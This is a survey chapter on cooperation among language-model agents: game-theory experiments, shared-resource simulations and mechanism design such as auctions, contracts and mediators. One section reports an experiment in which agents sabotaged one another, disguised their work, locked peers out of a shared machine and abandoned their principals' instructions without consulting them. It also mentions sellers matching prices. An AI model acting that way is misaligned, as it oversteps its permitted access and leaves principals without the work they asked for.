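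These partners did not react to what the models did, so a model that cooperated lost points and gained nothing in return. The prompt asked for as many points as possible in the long run. By that standard, Llama 3, the newest model, played best against most partners, but it cooperated with the one partner it could have exploited in every round. The experiment measures how generous a model is. It can't show whether two models would build up cooperation by reciprocating, because the models never played a partner that responded to them.

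### Models that reason before they answer

In late 2024 developers began to release reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared three of them with ordinary models from the same developers. Each model made 100 separate decisions in each game. In the public goods game, four players could contribute to a pool that was doubled and then split equally, so each unit contributed returned half a unit to the player who gave it.

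| Model | Reasons first | Cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperation in a single public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 95% | 96% |
| o1 | Yes | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 0% | 0% |

Models from the same developer can differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also varied how much a single model reasoned. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of public goods games when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated even without explicit reasoning, so reasoning is not the only influence on cooperation.

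In a single round, defecting always brings the higher payoff, and a model that works through the payoffs will find this out. Tewolde and colleagues' *CoopEval* found that recent models do defect in single rounds. The same models might still cooperate when their choices affect later payoffs.

Li and Shirado therefore also ran a repeated version, telling the agents only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of four agents, in every possible mix of GPT-4o and o1, played ten rounds of the public goods game, with 100 groups for each mix. The all-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating and earned 3,932 points on average, while the all-o1 groups earned 740. In groups with two of each, cooperation started at 57.5 per cent and ended below 50 per cent. The o1 agents contributed more than they did in all-o1 groups, but the GPT-4o agents reduced their contributions by a larger amount. Within mixed groups,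 o1 agents earned more than GPT-4o agents, but each additional o1 agent lowered the group's earnings.

Language models' training data probably includes the claim that cooperation pays in repeated games, which was one reason for the vague prompt. Any experiment with a famous game has this problem, since a model may repeat a textbook answer that it would not apply to an unfamiliar situation. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid it in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* by measuring cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma described without the game's usual language.

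A second experiment, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result in longer games. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds. The tokens they contributed were increased by 60 per cent and then split equally. The game did have one added rule, which let agents choose each round between a plain group and a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. The prompts did not tell the agents what to aim for.

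Copies of Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average and copies of GPT-4o 13.7. The reasoning model o1-preview contributed 9.2, and the smaller o1-mini 5.4. In 69 per cent of its decisions o1-mini gave a quarter of its tokens or less, and its written explanations often stated that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. Most of the ordinary models joined the group with sanctions almost every time and gave far more rewards than punishments.

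The same experiment contains evidence against a simple link between reasoning and selfishness. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran another reasoning model, o3-mini, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. The samples are small, with five runs for most models and one each for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort. Something else in the training of the o1 models may explain part of their behaviour.

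Reasoning models may also defect because they focus on the current round. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models against four zero-determinant strategies, two extortionate and two generous, in 50 games of 30 rounds each. The two ordinary models often kept cooperating with partners that exploited them. The three reasoning models gave too much weight to the immediate payoff, and several of them reciprocated only after a short reminder to maximise the total over all rounds.

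### Longer records of past play

An agent needs some memory to reciprocate, though tit for tat needs only the last round. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of past rounds a model could see from 0 to 80. Each of seven open models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and a trust game with copies of itself. The prompts asked the models to maximise their long-term total. After each round the game continued with probability 0.99, up to a limit of 500 rounds, so future rounds mattered far more than grim trigger needs to sustain cooperation.

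In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the record of past rounds grew longer. In the other ten, it stayed at 95 per cent or above. One of the steepest falls was in GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, which cooperated in 92 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when it could see two past rounds and in 21 per cent when it could see 80.

Liu and colleagues traced the fall in cooperation to the content of the record. When they replaced the real record with an invented one of the same length in which everyone had cooperated, much of the cooperation returned. In a long record, one defection and the retaliation that follows it remain visible for dozens of rounds, and the models keep responding to them. The decline was often smaller when the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

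The models that kept cooperating wrote more about future rounds in their reasoning. To test whether this affected cooperation, Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. After this training, its cooperation rate when given an 80-round record was 15 to 79 percentage points higher across the four games. However, 98 per cent of the training examples ended in a cooperative move, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

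Liu and colleagues ran each setting only three times, and runs of the same model could differ widely when the records were long. A longer record also doesn't always reduce cooperation. Fontana and colleagues found that Llama 2, facing a partner that always defected, stopped cooperating when it could see ten past rounds but gradually returned to full cooperation when it could see the whole game.

### Contributing when it does not pay

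Cooperation between copies of a model may look like a response to incentives when it is only the model's default behavior. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, separated the two with a collective-risk dilemma, a game devised to study climate policy. Six agents start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, every agent keeps what it has left. Otherwise, all the agents lose everything with probability *p*.

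If each agent contributes an equal share of the target, which is 20 units, it keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each agent keeps 40(1 − *p*) units on average. Reaching the target is therefore better for the group only if *p* is above 1/2. When *p* is 0, contributing helps nobody.

Huynh and colleagues tested five models of the kind that companies might run in large numbers, in 3,950 games, ten per condition. Four of the models contributed close to 20 units at every positive level of risk, and four contributed even when there was no risk. In the original experiment, groups of people reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent.

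To find out why, Huynh and colleagues first removed words such as "disaster" and "must" from the prompt, which changed little. They then added a statement that the agent cared only about its own final cash payoff. The table gives the average total contribution per agent under the neutral wording.

| Model | No risk, no stated goal | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
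|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

A single statement of the goal removed most of the pointless contributions of three models. Experiments that tell agents to maximise their points, as Fontana's and Liu's did, may therefore partly measure how a model follows that instruction, and they reveal less about what it would do for a principal who asked for something else. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a small contribution at low risk to the full share at high risk. Extreme caution might explain contributing at a risk of 10 per cent, but not at zero risk.

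When asked separately, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually identified which strategy had the higher payoff at each level of risk, yet they contributed nearly the same amount at low and high risk. GPT-4 had similarly predicted that its partner would alternate between choices but did not act on the prediction.

Mixed groups showed weaknesses that did not appear in games between copies of the same model. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time, because each contributed exactly 2 units per round. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of the six, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing in the last round, and groups that had contributed only their exact shares until then had no surplus to cover the shortfall. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which contributed slightly more than their share, could still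 reach the target with Qwen3-235B as a member.

### Sharing a lake

In a dilemma over a shared resource, agents also have to work out how much they can safely take. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a simulation called GovSim, in which five copies of a model fish in the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, learn what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if less than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses for good. Together, the agents can take 50 tons a month without reducing the stock. Split equally, that gives each agent 120 tons over 12 months, compared with 20 tons if they empty the lake in the first month.

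Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two versions with the same mathematics, a pasture and a polluted river, running each model five times in each scenario. GPT-4o preserved the resource for all 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7 and GPT-4 Turbo in 6. Most smaller models exhausted it in the first month, before they could talk. Among models that lasted longer, conversation reduced overuse by 21 per cent.

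Piatti and colleagues think most models failed to foresee the long-term effects of their catches. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt about what would happen if everybody took more than a certain amount, the resource lasted much longer. Greed alone does not explain these failures, because even a selfish agent does better to hold back when its partners do. If it took all the fish the others left in the first month, it would get 60 tons and the game would end.

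*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the lake version with three runs for most models and confirmed both results. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and the newer DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months without help. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, emptied the lake in the first month but lasted the full year with the extra sentence. That sentence stated the largest safe catch, so it may have helped more by doing the arithmetic for the agents than by prompting moral reasoning about everyone doing the same.

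Curvo and colleagues also tested groups that combined two models. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent preserved the lake in every run. The GPT-4o-mini agent took too much in the first month, then reduced its catch after the others explained the problem. With three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents, only one run in three lasted the year. When GPT-4o-mini agents were in the majority, the lake collapsed almost immediately. The DeepSeek-V3 agents could persuade the GPT-4o-mini agents to take less, but only if enough fish remained after the first catch.

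How the task was described also mattered. When Curvo and colleagues replaced the fish with household rubbish that the agents had to clear away, nearly all the models lasted the year, including GPT-4o-mini. Some groups discussed a rota for the work, which no group had done for the fishing.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how misleading a single test can be. It cooperated in 3 of Li and Shirado's 100 Prisoner's Dilemmas, contributed 14 of its 20 tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' public goods game, and managed the lake almost perfectly. An agent that works through the consequences has reason to defect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma but to show restraint on the lake. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) argues for this reason that evaluators should specify the environment rather than treat cooperation as a stable property of a model.

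### Generations and unfamiliar partners

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) examines whether groups of agents become more cooperative over generations. The agents played a donor game, a version of the donation game in which they choose how much to give. After each generation, the agents that had earned the most survived, and new agents could read the survivors' strategies before forming their own. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents.

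Whether agents cooperate also depends on how they are selected. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by a team including Vallinder and Hughes in which the agents' prompts evolved. Selecting the most successful individuals led to defection, while selecting the most successful groups preserved cooperation, as Nowak's rule for group selection would suggest.

The Concordia contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference applied Melting Pot's idea of testing agents with unfamiliar partners to language-model agents. Entrants designed agents to deal with these partners in situations described in ordinary language, such as haggling over a price or organising collective action. The organisers found that the agents still fell well short of reliable cooperation, especially where they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Such contests avoid the familiar payoff tables, but they make it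 harder to say exactly what an ideal agent would have done.

### Conflicting tasks on one system

Deployed agents usually receive a task rather than a payoff table, and may discover only later that another agent's task conflicts with theirs. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), the AI company Anthropic describes an experiment based on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, on a machine that all three could control. At first, none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and observed each one for four hours.

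With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, disguised their own, and in many runs locked the others out of the machine. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: one agent won by force, all but one gave up, all agreed to a truce, or the conflict never ended. In most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, either one agent won by force or the conflict never ended. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce.

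To reach a truce, agents had to recognise that the others were following conflicting instructions and meant no harm. They often apologised in notes to one another, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to decide. Mythos 5 was less peaceful than the 98 per cent figure suggests, because in some runs one agent won by force before giving up its advantage. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordination and can use force more quickly.

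Several groups of Mythos 5 agents settled the matter with a contest to see which language made the program run best. The agent working in Rust favoured a contest partly because Rust was likely to win, and looked for criteria that would seem neutral. The losers accepted the result and abandoned their instructions. The contest ended the fighting, but two of the three principals did not get what they had asked for, and nobody had consulted them about it. The experiment does not show whether a truce would be as likely between models from different developers, which may not interpret one another's messages so easily.

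### When the agents share a goal

Agents can fail to work together even without a conflict of interest. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each group had 12 hours and shared a forum and a code repository. Agents submitted changes to the code, which the group then had to merge into the main version. Anthropic tried five models and three ways of organising the work, one of which put a single agent in charge of the rest.

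The organisation made little difference, and all the games were bad. The models differed more in how they worked:

| Model | Changes merged | Work on shared files |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large groups | Agents edited the same files, and their changes often clashed |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little, since agents kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | A relatively large amount |

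With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 submitted 876 changes and Opus 4.6 submitted 980, but most were left unmerged. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such clashes mainly by keeping away from one another. Counting merged changes alone would make these two models look like good collaborators, so Anthropic also measured how much code each agent wrote in files that belonged to other agents.

Large groups did better at work they could divide. When 45 copies of Mythos Preview searched 15 software projects for security flaws and shared their findings, they found 266 flaws. Agents working separately in fixed places found 21, using about a quarter as much computation. In the code that both methods searched, they used about the same amount of computation per flaw and found mostly different flaws.

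### Copies that choose alike

Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents gave their line of work the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, and they ran into similar difficulties that they could have warned one another about. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which cut their rewards.

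Such uniformity can overload a shared resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. Each agent kept repeating its requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Behaving alike can also help agents cooperate against outsiders. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, sellers matched one another's prices even without a private channel.

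Anthropic expects deployed agents to be less uniform, because they will have different histories, instructions and underlying models. In laboratory experiments, uniformity limits what a large number of runs can establish. Collecting a hundred answers from one model to one prompt measures that model's tendency precisely, but it is more like asking one person a hundred times than asking a hundred people. A new model or a reworded prompt may give a different result, as the change from GPT-4o to o1 did.

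## Can contracts, mediators and other rules make cooperation pay?

Agents that defect in a single Prisoner's Dilemma may still cooperate if somebody changes the rules. Mechanism design is the search for rules that lead self-interested agents to a chosen outcome. This is difficult because agents may know things the designer does not, and they may gain by acting against the group's interest. Auctions deal mainly with hidden knowledge, while contracts and mediators deal with the temptation to defect.

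### Auctions that reward honesty

Suppose a company wants to give an hour on a fast computer to whichever of three agents values it most. The agents value it at 10, 7 and 4, but each knows only its own value. If the company asks them, all three have reason to exaggerate. If it sells the hour to the highest bidder at the price bid, each agent has reason to bid less than its value, and how much less depends on what it expects the others to bid. The agent that values the hour at 10 might bid 6 and lose to a bid of 6.5 from the agent that values it at 7.

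In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three agents bid their true values, the first agent wins, pays 7 and makes a profit of 3.

No agent can do better by lying, whatever the others bid. An agent's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, which is the highest of the other bids, *p*. An agent with value *v* gains *v* − *p* by winning, so it benefits only if *v* is above *p*, and bidding *v* makes it win in exactly those cases. If the first agent bid 12, the change would matter only if *p* were between 10 and 12, and the agent would then pay more than the hour is worth to it. If it bid 8, the change would matter only if *p* were between 8 and 10, and it would then miss a profit. The second agent could win only by bidding more than 10, and it would then pay 10 for an hour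 worth 7 to it.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism extends this idea to any choice among outcomes. Each agent states how much it values every possible outcome. The mechanism selects the outcome *x* with the highest total stated value, and charges each agent the amount by which its presence makes the others worse off. Agent *i*'s payoff is then

*v*ᵢ(*x*) + Σ *b*ⱼ(*x*) − *h*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ(*x*) is its true value for the outcome, the sum covers what the other agents say the outcome is worth to them, and *h*ᵢ is the highest total the others could have had without agent *i*. Agent *i* cannot affect *h*ᵢ. If it tells the truth, the mechanism chooses *x* to maximise the first two terms, which is just what the agent would choose for itself. The second-price auction is a special case, since without the first agent the others would have had 7. The Clarke tax and Nisan and Ronen's payments for network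 links follow the same principle.

The designer usually cannot return the agents' payments without giving them a new reason to lie, and in some problems, such as trade between one buyer and one seller, an outsider may have to add money. The mechanism must also find the best possible outcome, which can take too long to compute. It protects only against agents that lie alone. Suppose a project is worth 2 to each of two agents and −6 to a third. The total is −2, so the project should not go ahead. If the first two both claim a value of 10, it goes ahead. Neither of them pays anything, because the other's claim alone would have been enough for the project to go ahead, and the third agent loses 6.

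### Contracts

In the Prisoner's Dilemma neither agent has anything to hide. Both know all the payoffs and both defect anyway. A contract can help by moving payoff from one agent to the other. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, give an example whose payoffs are those of the running example with 3 subtracted from each. Under their contract, any agent that defects pays the other 1.5, and if both defect the payments cancel. With the 3 added back, the table becomes:

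| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Agent defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, an agent gets 2 from cooperating rather than 1.5 from defecting if the other agent cooperates, and 1.5 rather than 1 if the other defects. Any payment above 1 makes cooperation dominant, because without the contract an agent gains exactly 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Both agents have reason to sign, since they get 2 each with the contract and 1 each without it, and neither has to pay if both behave rationally.

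The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can often use bargaining to deal with the harm they do to one another. If everyone's legal rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, they should reach an efficient result. In the running example, B's cooperation costs B 1 and brings A 2, so both are better off if A pays B any sum between 1 and 2 to cooperate.

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; final version 2005) tested this reasoning. In its model, each player first announces how much it will pay the other after each possible combination of actions. These promises are binding, but nobody else has to agree to them. Then the players choose their actions. The conditions strongly favour Coase's argument, since everyone knows the payoffs, contracts cost nothing and courts enforce them. Yet in many games the players end up with an inefficient result.

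One of Jackson and Wilkie's examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two people can contribute to a public good:

| | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Does not** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each player promises the other 2 for contributing. Mutual contribution is then an equilibrium, because a player that stops contributing gains 2 from the game and loses the promised 2. But player A can do better by instead promising B 1.1 if B contributes alone, and 5 whenever A itself contributes. The promise of 5 makes contributing too expensive for A, so B can be sure that A will not contribute. B then contributes alone, which gives it −1 + 1.1 = 0.1 instead of 0. A gets 4 − 1.1 = 2.9 and never has to pay the 5.

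B can use the same trick. By adjusting the figures, each player can secure almost 3 whatever the other promises, but mutual contribution yields only 4 in total, which is too little to give both players that much. In the running example, the trick would yield 3 − 1 = 2, no more than mutual cooperation does, so cooperation can just barely survive there.

Coase's argument is stronger when only one side's actions affect the other. *Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games* (2015) reports that Jackson and Wilkie's analysis supports it for a polluter and its victim, if both know all the payoffs. Where unilateral promises fail, Jackson and Wilkie expect people to develop other institutions, such as limits on the contracts they may offer or agreements that bind both sides and that a third party supervises.

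One possible rule limits the size of each promise. In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) let players add to their promises in small steps, continuing only while everyone agrees. In one example, two players get 0 each if both choose option A, 10 and −3 if both choose option B, and −2 each if they choose differently. Switching from A to B would raise the total by 7 but leave the second player worse off. If no step may exceed 1, the first player can promise the second player 1 more in each of six rounds, after which choosing B together would give them 4 and 3. If either player departs from this plan, both go back to A and get 0. No single step is large enough to make leaving A alone worthwhile, so neither player can dictate the outcome with one promise. Geffner and colleagues proved that, apart from some unusual cases, this procedure can support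 any outcome with the highest possible total payoff, as long as everyone prefers it to an existing equilibrium.

Christoffersen and colleagues require consent instead. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If the agents can observe everything relevant and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total payoff. However, the proposer can keep the whole gain. In the running example, A could charge B a signing fee of 1, leaving A with 3 and B with 1, which is what B would get without a contract. Efficiency is no longer guaranteed if several agents can make proposals, although that may seem fairer.

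### Mediators

Some agents cannot pay each other, or value different things that no payment can convert. They may still be able to use a mediator, a third party that acts for any agent that asks it to. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory of such mediators in a 2009 paper. The mediator publishes in advance what it will do in every case. In the running example, it could cooperate on behalf of both agents if both delegate their decision to it, and defect on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. An agent's payoffs are then:

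| | Other delegates | Other cooperates directly | Other defects directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate directly** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect directly** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating to the mediator is never worse than defecting directly, and it is better if the other agent also delegates. The agents don't need to interact again or pay each other, but they do need to trust the mediator to follow its published plan. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by delegating alone.

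To resolve the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator has to be able to act. Tewolde and colleagues point out that advice from a third party is not enough, and neither is a rule that lets one agent commit to its action first, because in both cases an agent still does better by defecting.

### Rules that users make for themselves

In the examples so far, an outsider designed or enforced the rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that did much of the designing and enforcing themselves, and shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared groups that shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation water, some of them successfully for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the common summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The rule was easy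 to check because everyone could see how many cows a neighbour had kept over winter.

Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements for managing a shared resource had several features in common. They made clear who could use the resource, and their rules suited local conditions. Most users could take part in changing the rules. The people who watched for violations were users themselves or answered to them. Penalties were small for a first offence and grew with repeated offences. Users had a cheap way to settle disputes, and government authorities let them organise.

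These features help with second-order free riders, who leave others to punish rule-breakers. In some irrigation systems, farmers took turns drawing water, and the next in line had an incentive to check that the previous one stopped on time. Ostrom's evidence comes from case studies of people who knew one another and expected to stay, conditions that may not hold for programs that anyone can copy or delete. Her principles are also not a universal solution. Baumann notes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that research on shared resources has found none, whether in state control or in private ownership.

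### Four kinds of rule, tested on language models

CoopEval, the set of tests that the running example comes from, is the first direct comparison of such rules among AI agents. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and ran every pairing three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

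The models played four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a Traveler's Dilemma with numbers from 2 to 5, and a trust game. In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest more money with another, which decides at the same time whether to share the returns. If the first agent invests and the second shares, they get 10 each. If the first invests but the second keeps the returns, the first gets 0 and the second gets 20. If the first doesn't invest more and the second doesn't share, they get 4 each.

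Tewolde and colleagues added these rules to the games:

- **Repetition.** The same agents meet again with probability 0.8 and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Agents change partners after every round. In one version they see their new partner's recent record. In a fuller version they also see the records of that partner's earlier partners, and so on.
- **Mediation.** Each agent proposes a mediator, the agents vote, and each then decides whether to delegate to the winner.
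- **Contracts.** Each agent proposes a set of payments and the agents vote. The winning contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it.

A theorem shows why all of these mechanisms could work. In any one-round game, if every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium of the game, then adding mediation or contracts creates a subgame perfect equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. Repetition and the fuller reputation system do the same if the continuation probability is high enough.

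The proof adapts grim trigger to each rule. The agents follow a plan that leads to the better outcome, and they return to the old equilibrium if anyone deviates. Under mediation, the agents all propose and approve the same mediator, which plays the better outcome if everyone delegates and the old equilibrium otherwise. If a different mediator wins the vote, the agents ignore it. Under contracts, an agent that complies collects a large sum from each of the others, so complying is dominant once the contract is in force, and the payments cancel when everyone complies. The theorem shows only that a good equilibrium exists, and rejecting every contract and always defecting is also an equilibrium.

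The table gives results as a percentage of the possible gain, where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rule | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32 | – |
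| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 23 | – |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80 | 100 |

Without added rules, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, including those that did not reason first. The link between reasoning and selfishness in earlier experiments therefore does not explain these results. Under the added rules, the models cooperated because it raised their own payoffs, and their written reasoning was still mostly about those payoffs and equilibrium.

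### Why equally good rules gave unequal results

Some rules leave agents more to work out than others. With contracts, one good proposal is often enough. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made cooperating at least as good for an agent as defecting, whatever the others did. Once such a contract takes effect, an agent doesn't need to predict what its partners will do. With a mediator, delegating benefits an agent only if the others delegate too. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator, which explains much of the gap between mediation and contracts. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that an action was best but chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

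When a game is repeated, agents have to build up cooperation through their own behaviour. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, and many groups never recovered.

Reputation is the hardest mechanism for an agent to use, because the agent has to judge a stranger from its record. The models defected in 80 to 100 per cent of cases against partners that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record. Cooperation was lower with the fuller record, although in theory that record should help because it separates cheats from agents that punished a cheat. Cooperation under reputation also tended to rise when the models saw fewer past rounds, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that long records can damage cooperation. More puzzlingly,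 it tended to rise when another round was less likely.

Contracts also require the strongest assumption, which is that agents can't break them. The experiment's software transferred the points automatically, so no agent could sign a contract and then withhold the points. Their complexity may also be a weakness. In a stag hunt that Tewolde and colleagues added as a check, contracts were the only rule under which GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B failed to cooperate reliably.

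The last column of the table shows what might happen if users moved to whichever models earned most. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. Without added rules, selection removed the more cooperative agents and payoffs fell further. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removed the models that handled the rules badly, and agents achieved almost all the possible gain. They did not run this calculation for reputation, because those agents kept changing partners and so had no fixed pairings to compare.

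A model that did well early could do badly later. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B at first averaged a payoff of 1.78, more than the 1.5 that mutual cooperation gives. Claude averaged 0.85, less than it would have got if everyone had defected, because it was sometimes too generous and occasional defectors benefited. As those defectors became rarer, Claude's results improved and Qwen3-30B's worsened, until selection eliminated Qwen3-30B. These figures vary widely between runs, and the calculation covers only six general-purpose models. A developer could train a new model to look for weaknesses in the rules, and nobody knows whether cooperation would survive that.

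### Rules found by learning

A designer needs to know the game well to write good rules, but a program might discover them by trial and error. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) added a "planning agent" to games between two simple learning programs. After each round, the planner could give either player a reward or a fine of up to 3 points. Its objective was to maximise the players' total payoff, excluding these rewards and fines.

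The planner cannot learn this in the ordinary way, because its rewards affect only what the players learn to do later, not their current actions. Baumann and colleagues therefore had the planner predict each player's next learning step, as LOLA does, and choose incentives that would raise the total payoff after that step.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players learned to defect without the planner but to cooperate when it was present. The planner first rewarded cooperation, then switched to fining defection once cooperation was common. Fining cost less because there was little defection left to fine, and the amount the planner handed out each round shrank towards zero. When Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off after 4,000 rounds, cooperation lasted in some games and needed continued intervention in others. In theory, it should last in a stag hunt, because hunters who already cooperate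 have no reason to stop, but in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma the temptation to defect returns as soon as the fines end.

The AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce published in 2022, applied a similar idea to taxes. Simulated workers with different skills gathered materials, traded and built houses, while a planner learned to set income tax rates. The workers and the planner kept adapting to each other, and some workers learned to shift income between periods to pay less tax. The planner's rates still balanced equality and productivity better than standard tax formulas did. The workers were simple programs in a small simulated world, so a real government could not rely on these rates.

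Learning agents can also choose their own contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In Cleanup, an agent could propose that whenever one of them removed a piece of waste, the others would pay that agent. In a traffic game, an ambulance was stuck behind cars and could offer to pay them to let it pass. The ambulance lost 100 points for every moment of delay, while each car lost only 1.

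Ordinary reinforcement learning found good contracts in the simple games but did badly in Cleanup with four or eight agents. To judge whether a contract is worth proposing, an agent must predict how others will behave under it, and early in training the agents haven't yet learned how to behave under any contract. Christoffersen and colleagues solved this by splitting the training into two stages. For the first nine tenths, the agents played under randomly chosen contracts. The researchers then froze that behaviour and trained the agents only to propose, accept and reject contracts. In the three more complex games, the agents did at least as well as a single program controlling all of them, except in a two-agent version of Harvest that had enough apples for both.

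Agents that could reward each other without a contract did much worse. A gift that nobody has committed to in advance does not change the equilibria of a game. The contracts worked partly because the researchers had written a suitable template for each game, so the agents only had to choose the size of the payment. The contracts also changed the agents' rewards directly, so the agents could not break them.

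### Markets for AI agents

Rules for a whole economy of agents exist mostly as proposals. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade with one another faster than people can supervise them. They call a set of linked markets where agents do this a "sandbox economy", and describe it as permeable if events inside it can affect the human economy. As a warning, they cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden fall in American share prices to which automated trading is thought to have contributed. They believe a large, highly permeable agent economy will emerge by accident unless people design something else.

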